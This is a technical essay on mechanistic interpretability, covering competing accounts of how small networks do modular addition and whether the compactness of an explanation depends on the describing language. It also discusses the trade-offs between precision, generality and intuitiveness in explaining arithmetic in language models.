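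Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The *clock* algorithm, described by Nanda and colleagues, adds the two angles, so all pairs with the same sum land on the same point of the circle. This requires multiplying values that depend on one number by values that depend on the other. The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 both lie towards 2, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, with a thin slice of pizza around each half of it, and the network must compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons can easily compute.

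This method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In general, the pizza algorithm's score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the clock's is only the second factor. The first factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3 but 0 for 1 and 7. There are no exact opposites among 59 numbers, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores, so the network needs circles with other frequencies to tell their sums apart.

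Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between a and b. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% overall and dropped to zero at particular differences, as the pizza formula predicts. In the network with ordinary attention, removing circles did not cause errors at particular differences.

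They also measured whether small changes to the stored values for a and for b affect a score in the same way. The effects should be the same if the network averages the two, but generally not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in these networks. They looked at the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency to see what shape the 3,481 pairs of numbers form. The clock algorithm should produce a circle, because attention has already added the angles, while the pizza algorithm should produce a filled disc.

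They found a disc in both kinds of network, including the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The pattern held when they trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In networks with either kind of attention, the two numbers in that pair were usually equal or close together, as one would expect if the neurons receive the sum of two points on a circle.

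A design without attention, which passes the two numbers to the neurons separately, gave a different shape. Its neurons can shift the waves for a and b independently. The pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that under some assumptions about the neurons, the disc and the torus are the only possible shapes. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

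The two kinds of attention still differ, however. The appendices report a small but statistically significant difference in which pairs activate the neurons most, and a difference labelled very strong in how similar the effects of a and b are. Some first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also respond to a wave in a + b, the term that the clock algorithm needs, so attention does some of the multiplying. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a related abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes both patterns in both kinds of network, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the scores. On this view, Zhong and colleagues saw a real difference of degree but treated it as a difference between two algorithms.

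### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* goes further and proposes one algorithm for all these designs, based on the *Chinese Remainder Theorem*. For example, to add 45 and 56 modulo 91, one can add them modulo 7 and modulo 13 instead, since 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the numbers are 3 and 0, so the sum is 3. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, so the sum is 10. The numbers below 91 that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88, and only 10 also leaves 3 after division by 7. The answer is 10, which matches 101 − 91. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number below the product of the smaller divisors leaves the required remainders, if those divisors have no common factor other than 1.

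Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets. A neuron can pick out a coset with a wave. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60.

But 59 and 113 are prime and can't be split up like this. The proposal is that networks use *approximate cosets* instead. Modulo 67, which is also prime, a wave of frequency 11 doesn't quite repeat after six numbers, but its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are nearly equal: 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The near-ties between answers 8 or 16 apart in the network that adds modulo 113 are another example. As in the exact theorem, each frequency leaves a set of possible answers, and only the right answer is in every set.

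The proposal predicts how many frequencies a network needs. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the exact theorem never requires more than log₂ n divisors. The paper proves that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is also enough to give the right answer a clear lead with a given probability. For n = 91, a rough calculation suggests that four or five frequencies would give the right answer an even chance of leading by at least 15% of the top score. In networks trained with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus.

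Networks with a single layer of neurons that receive the one-hot inputs directly are an exception, because they learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding another layer, or a trainable weight matrix that transforms the inputs first, reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

### Discovery or coarser description

Any two mechanisms for the same task fit a common description if it is vague enough. For example, "it adds modulo 113" describes the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a memorised table. We learn something about the networks from a unifying description only if they could have failed to fit it.

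Part of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem fails this test. An approximate coset can start and stop at almost any distance from its centre, so a wave of any frequency is high on some approximate coset. According to the appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, every neuron that computes a wave satisfies the paper's theorem about approximate cosets. Anyone who already knows that the neurons compute waves therefore learns nothing further by finding approximate cosets. The history of the idea supports this. The researchers had expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Instead, networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't. The researchers saw no important difference between the two kinds of neuron, so they widened the definition of a coset to cover both.

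The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is a real finding, because the number could have grown in proportion to n, as it does in the exceptional design. Networks that add modulo 66 also learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than others, which gives some support to the comparison with the theorem. But neither result shows that clocks and pizzas have the same steps. The paper compares its abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which remains the same method whichever data structure stores the list of places to visit. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it does so and from what carries it out. The appendix places the unification at the level of what the system computes, while Zhong and colleagues were asking about the steps it uses.

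The disc is stronger evidence that the networks share a solution, because it concerns the steps of the computation. If the published clock network had added the angles before its first layer of neurons, the researchers would have found a circle. Counting the torus as the same solution is more a matter of choice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it, but flattening loses information that affects the answers. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 land on the same point of the disc. On the torus they stay apart, and the neurons respond about equally strongly to all pairs. This difference matters for predicting which sums the network will be least sure of, but not for knowing how many frequencies to look for.

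The combined account of permutations is a discovery by the same test. It is more detailed than either of the accounts it combines, it explains why networks learn one representation more often than another of the same size, and nearly half of the networks did not fit it. It also bears on the conjecture in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* that networks will learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained had neurons that respond to cosets, so they would all support the conjecture, including those whose method nobody has fully explained.

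## Whether compactness depends on the language used

The experts on matrices and on cosets each had a short account of the permutation networks, in terms that many other readers would have to look up. The number of bits in such an account depends on the language used, since a language with a word for "coset" gives different lengths from one without it. This is a problem for people who want explanations to be compact and exact, and who hope to compare them by counting bits instead of asking readers what they find clear.

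### The shortest program

The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives examples, each 10,000 bits long. One repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program prints it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly must contain the whole sequence. For a random sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s, the shortest program is roughly 7,200 bits long.

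These lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose someone has a program in language B and wants a program in language A that prints the same string. They can write an interpreter in A, which is a program that carries out programs written in B, and attach the B program to it. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The trick also works in the other direction, so for every string x

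|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A and K_B are the complexities in the two languages, and c depends on the languages but not on x. This is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. It holds for *universal* languages, in which one can write an interpreter for any other language. All ordinary programming languages are universal.

A constant c of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a billion bits, but a string with a complexity of 100 bits in one language could have a complexity of 10,100 bits in the other. Grünwald therefore warns that the theorem is not very informative for small amounts of data. According to *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), in practice the constant is always large enough to produce very different complexity values, especially for strings shorter than the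 software that runs the language.

Also, no program can find the shortest program for every string. Grünwald's practical alternative is a more limited language, in which one can always calculate the length of the shortest description. Any such language misses some regularities, so whoever chooses it also chooses which regularities count.

### Rigged languages

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how much the choice of language can matter. If a string s records a million coin tosses, its shortest program in an ordinary language is almost certainly about a million bits long. But one could invent a language in which the program 0 prints s, and any program that begins with 1 runs the rest as an ordinary program. In this language s has a complexity of one bit. The language is also universal, and no other string takes more than one extra bit. The invariance theorem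 still holds, because an interpreter for the new language has to contain s, which makes c about a million.

An obvious objection to Müller's example is that nobody would use such a language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests calling a language natural if it has a short interpreter in an agreed reference language, which would exclude Müller's example. But the treatise concedes that there is no agreed reference language, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

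Müller looked for a definition that needs no reference language. Fixing the first bit of every program turns one language into another. Fixing it at 1 in the rigged language, for example, gives the ordinary language, but going the other way takes about a million correct bits, because they have to spell out s. A random walk that fixes one bit at a time should therefore rarely reach rigged languages, and the share of time it spends at each language could measure how natural that language is. But Müller proved that these shares never stabilize when the walk covers all universal languages. The walk can move through languages that mostly imitate slightly altered copies of themselves and never return, which he compares to a computer virus.

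He expects every other attempt to fail too, because measuring an object requires first encoding it as a string, and there is always more than one way to do that. A description of a gas can list the positions of its particles first or their velocities first. Similarly, one can describe a neural network neuron by neuron or frequency by frequency.

If no language is neutral, one option is to choose a language that suits a particular reader. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, designed one for the patterns people notice in short sequences, built from operations such as printing and repeating. They wanted it to miss patterns that people miss, such as the one in this sequence:

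0010010000111111011010101000100010000101

Romano and colleagues call the first 40 binary digits of π after the point highly compressible, provided the language can calculate π. But 40 bits hold only five typed characters, so a program that calculates π from scratch would be longer than the sequence itself. Knowing about π shortens the description only if the language has π built in or the sequence is much longer.

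Romano and colleagues asked people who understood randomness well to make up random sequences. In the new language, these sequences were less complex than a computer's pseudorandom ones. When the researchers fitted the language to a person's early sequences, it predicted that person's later ones better than an average fit did. People therefore seem to differ measurably in the patterns they use.

### The bits in modular addition

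For the network that adds modulo 113, the length of a description depends heavily on its vocabulary. Listing all 12,769 sums takes about 87,000 bits, because each sum takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. The network uses five of the 56 frequencies. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five, so naming them takes log₂ 3,819,816, or about 22, bits.

The 22 bits that specify the frequencies are enough only for a reader who already has a template for the rest of the description. The template explains how the network stores waves, multiplies them and scores the answers, and it leaves blanks for the frequencies. Any other reader needs the template's definition first. If that definition takes 3,000 bits (about 375 typed characters) in a language without trigonometry, the whole description is 3,022 bits long, and the definition makes up more than 99% of it.

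That is still much shorter than the table, but it might not be with a smaller modulus. The network that He and colleagues studied adds modulo 23, and its table of 529 entries takes about 2,400 bits. The network uses all 11 possible frequencies, so a reader who has the template needs hardly any more bits to describe it. A reader without the template needs over 3,000, which is more than the table takes. If a compact description has to be much shorter than the table, the wave description of this network is compact only in a language that includes the template. Whether the same mechanism counts as clean can therefore depend on the language.

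The definition adds less to the length of each description when many descriptions share it. Someone who describes 100 networks that add modulo 113 needs to define the template only once, so the definition adds an average of 30 bits per network.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. It can take account of what a reader already knows, because y can represent the reader's vocabulary. For example, if x is a long passage repeated many times and y contains the passage once, K(x|y) is small even if K(x) is large.

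The 22 bits also leave out much of the network. Recording the strength of each of the five waves to 8 bits would add 40 bits. Saying which frequency each of the 433 single-frequency neurons uses would add about 1,000. Then there are the errors. Grünwald describes a *two-part code*, whose length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data once one has the hypothesis, including any corrections. Ten waves reproduce the 57,856 weights between the neurons and the scores to within 0.55%. Correcting the remaining errors would take 57,856 bits even at one bit per weight. Twenty-two bits are therefore enough to pick out the frequencies, but nowhere near enough to describe the network exactly.

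The description "a + b mod 113" is even shorter. A reader who knows modular addition needs only the modulus, which takes 7 bits and is also needed in the wave description. But "a + b mod 113" describes only the network's behaviour, so it would fit a memorised table equally well. Counting bits can help to choose between descriptions only if they are already faithful enough to the mechanism.

### Predicates and patterns

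Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary words in 1955. He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". Which hypothesis is shorter depends on the language. The first looks simpler to English speakers because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is the same with the colours swapped, would have to mention a date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman proposed preferring words with a record of use in successful predictions, which makes the choice depend on a community's history.

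David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, whatever anyone calls them. If any language were allowed, one could shorten even a complicated theory to "everything is F", where F is a basic predicate that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. Lewis concluded that one should compare the simplicity of theories only in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties.

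Applying this to networks requires saying which of a network's properties are natural. Experiments can narrow the choice. Removing the five frequencies from the adding network's scores ruins its answers, while removing others does no harm, so there is more reason to call those five natural than an arbitrary set of directions. But this is no reason to prefer "wave" to "rotation" or "convolution", because all three words describe the same steps.

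Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a pattern can exist even if nobody can see it. He printed six frames of 900 dots, each showing the same black and white bars with random errors added. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to send the rule for the bars and the positions of those dots, at about 10 bits each. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the list of dots, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If someone converted a noisy frame into hexadecimal notation, people would probably see no pattern, but the bars would still be there.

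Dennett's distinction is much like the one between clean and legible mechanisms. But his "some description" has to be in some language, and its compactness may depend on which one. Dennett considered naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, but replied that a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and some of those names would take as many bits as the frame itself. His reply rules out a language with short names for all frames, but not Müller's language, which is fully general and still gives one random string a one-bit program.

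One remedy is to fix the language before looking at the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for any fixed language whose programs mark their own end. The probability that a random string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is less than 2^(−k), so fewer than one in a billion random strings would allow a saving of 30 bits. Someone who tries 1,000 languages and reports the best one should subtract about ten bits from the saving. Fourier analysis is about two centuries old, so nobody designed it to make this network look simple. Approximate cosets are more suspect, because the researchers widened their definition of a coset after seeing which frequencies the networks had learned.

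Two languages fixed in advance can still lead to different descriptions. Dennett imagines Jones, who predicts the next dot from a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a more complicated pattern that captures some regularity in those errors. Both get rich if they bet on their predictions, Brown because he makes fewer mistakes and Jones because he works faster and can place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has the right pattern.

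### Separating the reader's cost

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the length of an explanation into two parts. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to describe a network's components and how they connect. The *interpretation cost* is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts the reader understands. According to the paper, the representation cost depends only on the model, while the interpretation cost varies with the reader.

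The number of bits needed to represent a small network that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and a colour depends on how the network is divided and connected. If each weight takes 8 bits and each box or connection in the network's diagram takes 16, a single block with 256 weights and three diagram elements needs 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts, with the colour part still connected to the animal part, gives 208 weights and ten elements, or 1,824 bits. Removing that connection leaves 200 weights and nine elements, or 1,744 bits.

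The number of bits assigned to each element can reverse the direction of the change, which Gauderis and colleagues say matters more than the exact numbers assigned. At 80 bits per element, the single block is shorter, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the fully separated version. The length of a representation is therefore independent of the reader only after someone has chosen a code.

Under their *parsimony criterion*, compressing a description improves the explanation as a whole only when the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. Suppose describing a network in terms of waves reduces its representation cost from 100 to 60. The interpretation cost rises from 10 to 30 for a signal engineer, but from 10 to 70 for a newcomer, who has to learn what a frequency is. The new description therefore meets the criterion for the engineer but not for the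 newcomer.

| | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old description, either reader | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| New description, engineer | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| New description, newcomer | 60 | 70 | 130 |

The same compression makes the explanation shorter for the engineer but longer for the newcomer. If a second network uses the same concepts, however, the newcomer saves 40 twice and has to learn the concepts only once. The total saving of 80 is then greater than the 60 added by learning the concepts, so the new description is shorter for both readers.

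Gauderis and colleagues prove that these totals are upper limits on the length of the shortest explanation for a reader. The shortest explanation could be much shorter than the total, so a lower total doesn't guarantee a shorter one. The researchers also don't offer a way to measure a person's interpretation cost in bits, so for now the criterion is more useful for describing the trade-off than for deciding a particular case.

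Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for how well one can understand or approximate a model's structure, and compare it to Kolmogorov complexity. They use "explainability" for how well one can connect that structure to what scientists already know. On their account, Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1, because the law would have the same form. They think a model has to be at least partly interpretable before anyone can explain it, but that models are commonly interpretable without being explainable. For example, people can often inspect what a layer of an image network has learned without being able to relate it to any physical quantity.

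### Whether compression tracks understanding

Most methods for finding mechanisms try to reduce something like the representation cost, because a program can calculate it. This helps readers only if shorter descriptions also tend to be easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues think they often are, because the regularities a network uses to do a task are often the concepts people use to understand it. This is a form of explanatory optimism. They also cite practical successes, including parameter decomposition.

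The examples from language models are mixed. Llama's method of adding numbers on circles has a short description, but Goodfire expects people to find it alien. The rotating curve describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-break mechanism much more briefly than the list of feature interactions does, but it was much harder to find.

Gauderis and colleagues propose building the assumption into the code by giving shorter descriptions to structures that people are likely to find easy, such as those with few connections or few dimensions. They prove that compression always meets the parsimony criterion if a structure with a shorter description is never harder to interpret than one with a longer description. Their proofs don't assume that people can understand what networks learn. If a network has no simpler interpretation, such a code will fail to compress it.

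The condition is demanding, though, and fails even for the engineer in the table. Her interpretation cost rises from 10 to 30, although the new description is better for her overall. A code that met the condition for engineers might still fail it for newcomers. The guarantee depends on fitting the code to a particular reader's abilities, so it cannot show that compactness is independent of readers.

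### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Even with a suitable language, a reader may not have the computing power to use the shortest description. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity allow unlimited computation, which makes them a poor model of people. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, measures a program's length but not its running time.

Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a small secret number into a long string of digits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the secret number are enough to reproduce it. But if the generator is good, nobody without the secret number can distinguish the string from random digits in any feasible amount of time, so the short description is of no use to them.

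A trained network can also have a short description that reveals nothing about its mechanism. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and a training algorithm, which are both simple to describe. By Kolmogorov's measure, its weights therefore contain very little information, even though it plays better than any person. The same is true of the network that adds modulo 113. Its first grid of weights alone takes about 460,000 bits at 32 bits per number. A training script of 5,000 characters takes only 40,000 bits, and running it with the same random starting weights and software should reproduce every weight exactly. But a person who read the script would learn nothing about waves.

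Readers with limited computing power may do better with a longer description that contains more concepts. Finzi and Dennett both use the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A reader with unlimited computing power needs only this rule to predict the grid. Other readers can learn about *gliders*, groups of five cells that move diagonally across the grid, and predict where one will go without calculating every cell. The rule doesn't mention gliders, so adding them makes the description longer, but it makes predictions quicker. Dennett also describes an arrangement of about 10¹³ cells that works as a computer and plays chess. Someone who realised this could use the rules of chess to predict its next move, though they would sometimes be wrong.

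The adding network involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A reader who knows its five frequencies can work out which wrong answers score highest, but has to calculate 280 cosines, one for each frequency at each of the 56 possible distances from the right answer. A list of the 56 total scores would be longer than a list of the five frequencies, but the reader could find the highest scores without calculating anything.

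Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for such limits. They look for the model that gives the shortest two-part description of some data within a fixed computing budget. The length of that model is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that an observer with this budget can learn. The remaining bits count as random for that observer. Finzi and colleagues can estimate epiplexity for a neural network from how quickly its errors fall during training. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using epiplexity in future work on explanations. Researchers would then have to choose a computing budget as well as a language, and a budget suited to a data centre would be far too large for a person working by hand.

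## How precision, generality and intuitiveness come apart

Once researchers have chosen a language and a computing budget, they still have to decide how much of a network's behaviour a description must reproduce. A description that reproduces nearly all of it may be too long to hold in mind, while a shorter one may be wrong about many inputs. The dispute over the aim of interpretability would matter much less if a single explanation could be precise, general and intuitive. Work on modular addition, on arithmetic in language models and on individual neurons shows how close researchers have come to such an explanation.

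### Measuring the three qualities

For language models, the usual measure of precision is *loss*. For each token of a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the natural logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed. The loss is the average over many tokens, so better predictions give a lower loss. If researchers can run a description in place of the model, its precision is the share of the model's improvement over random weights that it recovers:

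(L₀ − L_D) / (L₀ − L_M)

Here L₀ is the loss with random weights, L_M is the trained model's loss and L_D is the description's loss.

To measure how general a description is, researchers must first set a required level of precision. They can then count the inputs, tasks or networks for which the description reaches that level. A stricter level may lower the count but cannot raise it. Measuring how intuitive the description is requires testing readers, for example by asking them which of two inputs the network is more likely to get wrong and giving them too little time to calculate the answer.

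### The scale of precision

*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) states that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Vaintrob calls this true but a bit banal, and describes two absurd ways to interpret a language model to show why it matters.

By counting short sequences of words, an ordinary computer can build a table of which token tends to follow each run of two or three others, with no neural network. Vaintrob says that such a table recovers almost all of a large Llama model's loss reduction. Suppose a model with random weights typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000, the table gives it 1 in 50 and the trained model gives it 1 in 8. The losses are 11.5, 3.9 and 2.1, so the table recovers 7.6 of the 9.4 points, or 81%. That doesn't mean the table explains 81% of what the model does, because the last few points of loss include most of what makes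 a language model useful. The table predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and worse than even much smaller transformers.

The other absurd interpretation would account for all the noise in the weights. Some of that noise comes from accidents in the training data, and some from the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some would remain even with unlimited data and training, because a network made of simple units can only approximate a smooth function such as a cosine.

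Vaintrob objects to the natural compromise of explaining everything that lowers the loss and ignoring the rest, because this would include a huge number of memorised examples. Networks seem to need only a fraction of their weights for general methods, and can use the rest to memorise individual examples, each of which lowers the training loss slightly. Measuring loss on new text excludes many of these examples, but not all. If fans have posted the same line from an obscure story a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training text and the test text, so memorising it lowers the loss on both. Vaintrob would rather describe such quotations collectively, by saying that the model has memorised many of them.

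Gaining precision therefore means losing generality. The general methods account for most of the loss reduction, and each further gain in precision requires facts that apply to fewer inputs. Vaintrob wants researchers to say how precise they intend to be. He suggests testing a finding at a chosen level of loss by repeating the experiment on a weaker version of the same model that has that loss, such as a copy saved during training. If a proposed mechanism is already present in a copy saved early in training, it belongs to a coarse description of the model. Repeating experiments this way can be expensive, and developers often don't publish the saved copies.

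### Scale as physicists treat it

Physicists use a procedure called *renormalisation* to work out which details they can ignore. A magnet, for example, contains a vast number of atoms that each act as a tiny magnet. Physicists can replace each block of atoms with its average, adjust the equations to suit the blocks, and repeat. Some quantities in the equations grow with each repetition and others shrink. A quantity that halves each time is less than a thousandth of its original size after ten repetitions, so a large-scale description can leave it out.

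Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, propose something similar for neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). They distinguish the finest detail that a network has learned from the finest detail that a researcher's tool can pick out. For example, a small sparse autoencoder may find a single direction for scientists, and a larger one may split it into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The split reveals something about the network if the network treats the three differently. Otherwise, the larger autoencoder has added detail that the network lacks. A good tool would pick out no finer detail than the network has learned, though it could stop at a coarser level.

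Greenspan and colleagues also want guarantees, or at least warning signs, about when the discarded details could change the result. Such guarantees would help with the safety proofs that small errors now make so loose. But the paper is a research plan, and they don't claim that networks obey the physicists' equations. Nor is it yet known what scale, the plan's central quantity, means in a language model. In a magnet it means distance, but in a language model it might mean the length of a passage, the strength of a pattern in the activations or some combination, and Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers will have to discover which.

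If the plan works, researchers will learn which levels of description a network has and how large an error each one allows. The levels would remain separate, just as a physicist who knows the equations for both atoms and magnets still uses the first set to study atoms and the second to design a motor.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The clock picture of modular addition is intuitive, but for two years it was incomplete. Researchers knew which waves entered the layer of neurons and which came out, but they had confirmed the step between only by running the layer on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a small transformer that adds modulo 59 and averages its two inputs, as in the pizza algorithm.

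Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs, so the neurons have to double it. Each neuron has its own phase φ and receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), multiplied by a factor that all the neurons share. It replaces negative values with zero and adds the result to the score for candidate c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

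The score adds up these contributions from neurons whose phases are spread round the circle. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ R(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here R replaces negative numbers with zero, and φ runs over a full turn from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score from the clock picture, so the area is largest when c is the correct answer.

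A finite network can only approximate the area. The standard method is to cover it with thin rectangles and add them up, and each neuron in effect supplies one rectangle. For example, when a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Twelve neurons with phases 30 degrees apart give rectangles with heights of 1, 0.433 (twice), −0.25 (twice) and 0 (seven times). The heights add up to 1.366 and each rectangle is 0.524 wide (a twelfth of a full turn), so the estimated area is 0.715. With 24 neurons the estimate is 0.678, which is within 2% of the exact value. In the trained network, the sizes of a neuron's weights determine the width of its rectangle, and the phases are only roughly evenly spaced. The network's measured error is between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency.

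This account also makes it possible to guarantee a limit on the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve changes by at most 2 per unit of phase, so inside a rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from that neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum differences gives a limit on the error that holds for every a, b and c. For 12 evenly spaced neurons the limit is 1.64, which is useless because the area itself is only 0.667. For 128 neurons it is 0.15. For the trained network, which has 512 neurons for its four frequencies, Yip and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 48% to 70% of the average size of the result.

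The guaranteed error bound is about ten to twenty times the measured error. The network's rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and many of the resulting errors cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation in the bound without much more calculation, and they say they don't completely understand the numerical integration.

The account also needed a correction to match the scores. The network averages its inputs, so the pizza formula should fit, but it accounted for only 86% of the variation in the scores, compared with 98% for the clock formula. The pizza formula falls short because most neurons also carry a weak wave at twice their main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weakest, when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. To predict which sums the network will answer with the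 least confidence, a reader has to know about this second wave, which neither the clock nor the pizza suggests.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts to test how general the account is. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires, and another 27 each had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In those 100 networks, the error of the numerical integration was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

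Finding the missing step made the explanation more precise without making it much longer, because one formula covers all the neurons at a frequency. It didn't make the explanation more intuitive, since most readers would need some calculus to follow the step, and they can already find near-ties on the clock face without knowing how the neurons double an angle. The two descriptions are compatible, so a reader can make predictions with the clock and use the integral to justify that description.

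### Many rules or one helix

Two groups of researchers have described arithmetic in language models very differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule is enough, but together they can single out an answer. If one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 130 to 165 and a third favours answers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies all three.

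Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. For each operation in Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for nearly all of the model's performance. A program matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to rules the researchers had defined in advance. It counted a match when the inputs that activated a neuron overlapped enough with the inputs a rule covers. Deleting all the neurons matched to one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers from 95% to about 66% on average, and by less on other problems.

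Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly mechanism. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. In their account, a model stores a number as a point on a *helix*, a shape like a coiled spring. One of the point's nine coordinates grows steadily with the number, and the other eight place it on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model then uses the clock rule to turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b.

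They tested the helix by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the model's activations for that number with the point on the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Restoring the original activations in full raised it by 8.34, and a generic summary of the activations, which used nine numbers as the helix does, raised it by 6.13. The table gives the helix's effect on six tasks as a share of the effect of full restoration.

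| Task | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| Add b | 86% |
| Subtract 23 | 95% |
| Divide by 5 and drop the remainder | 83% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 66% |
| Find the remainder after division by 2 | 113% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% |

The helix covers four of the six tasks at a required level of 80%, but only two at 90%. The generic summary did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so the models probably also use some other structure for those tasks.

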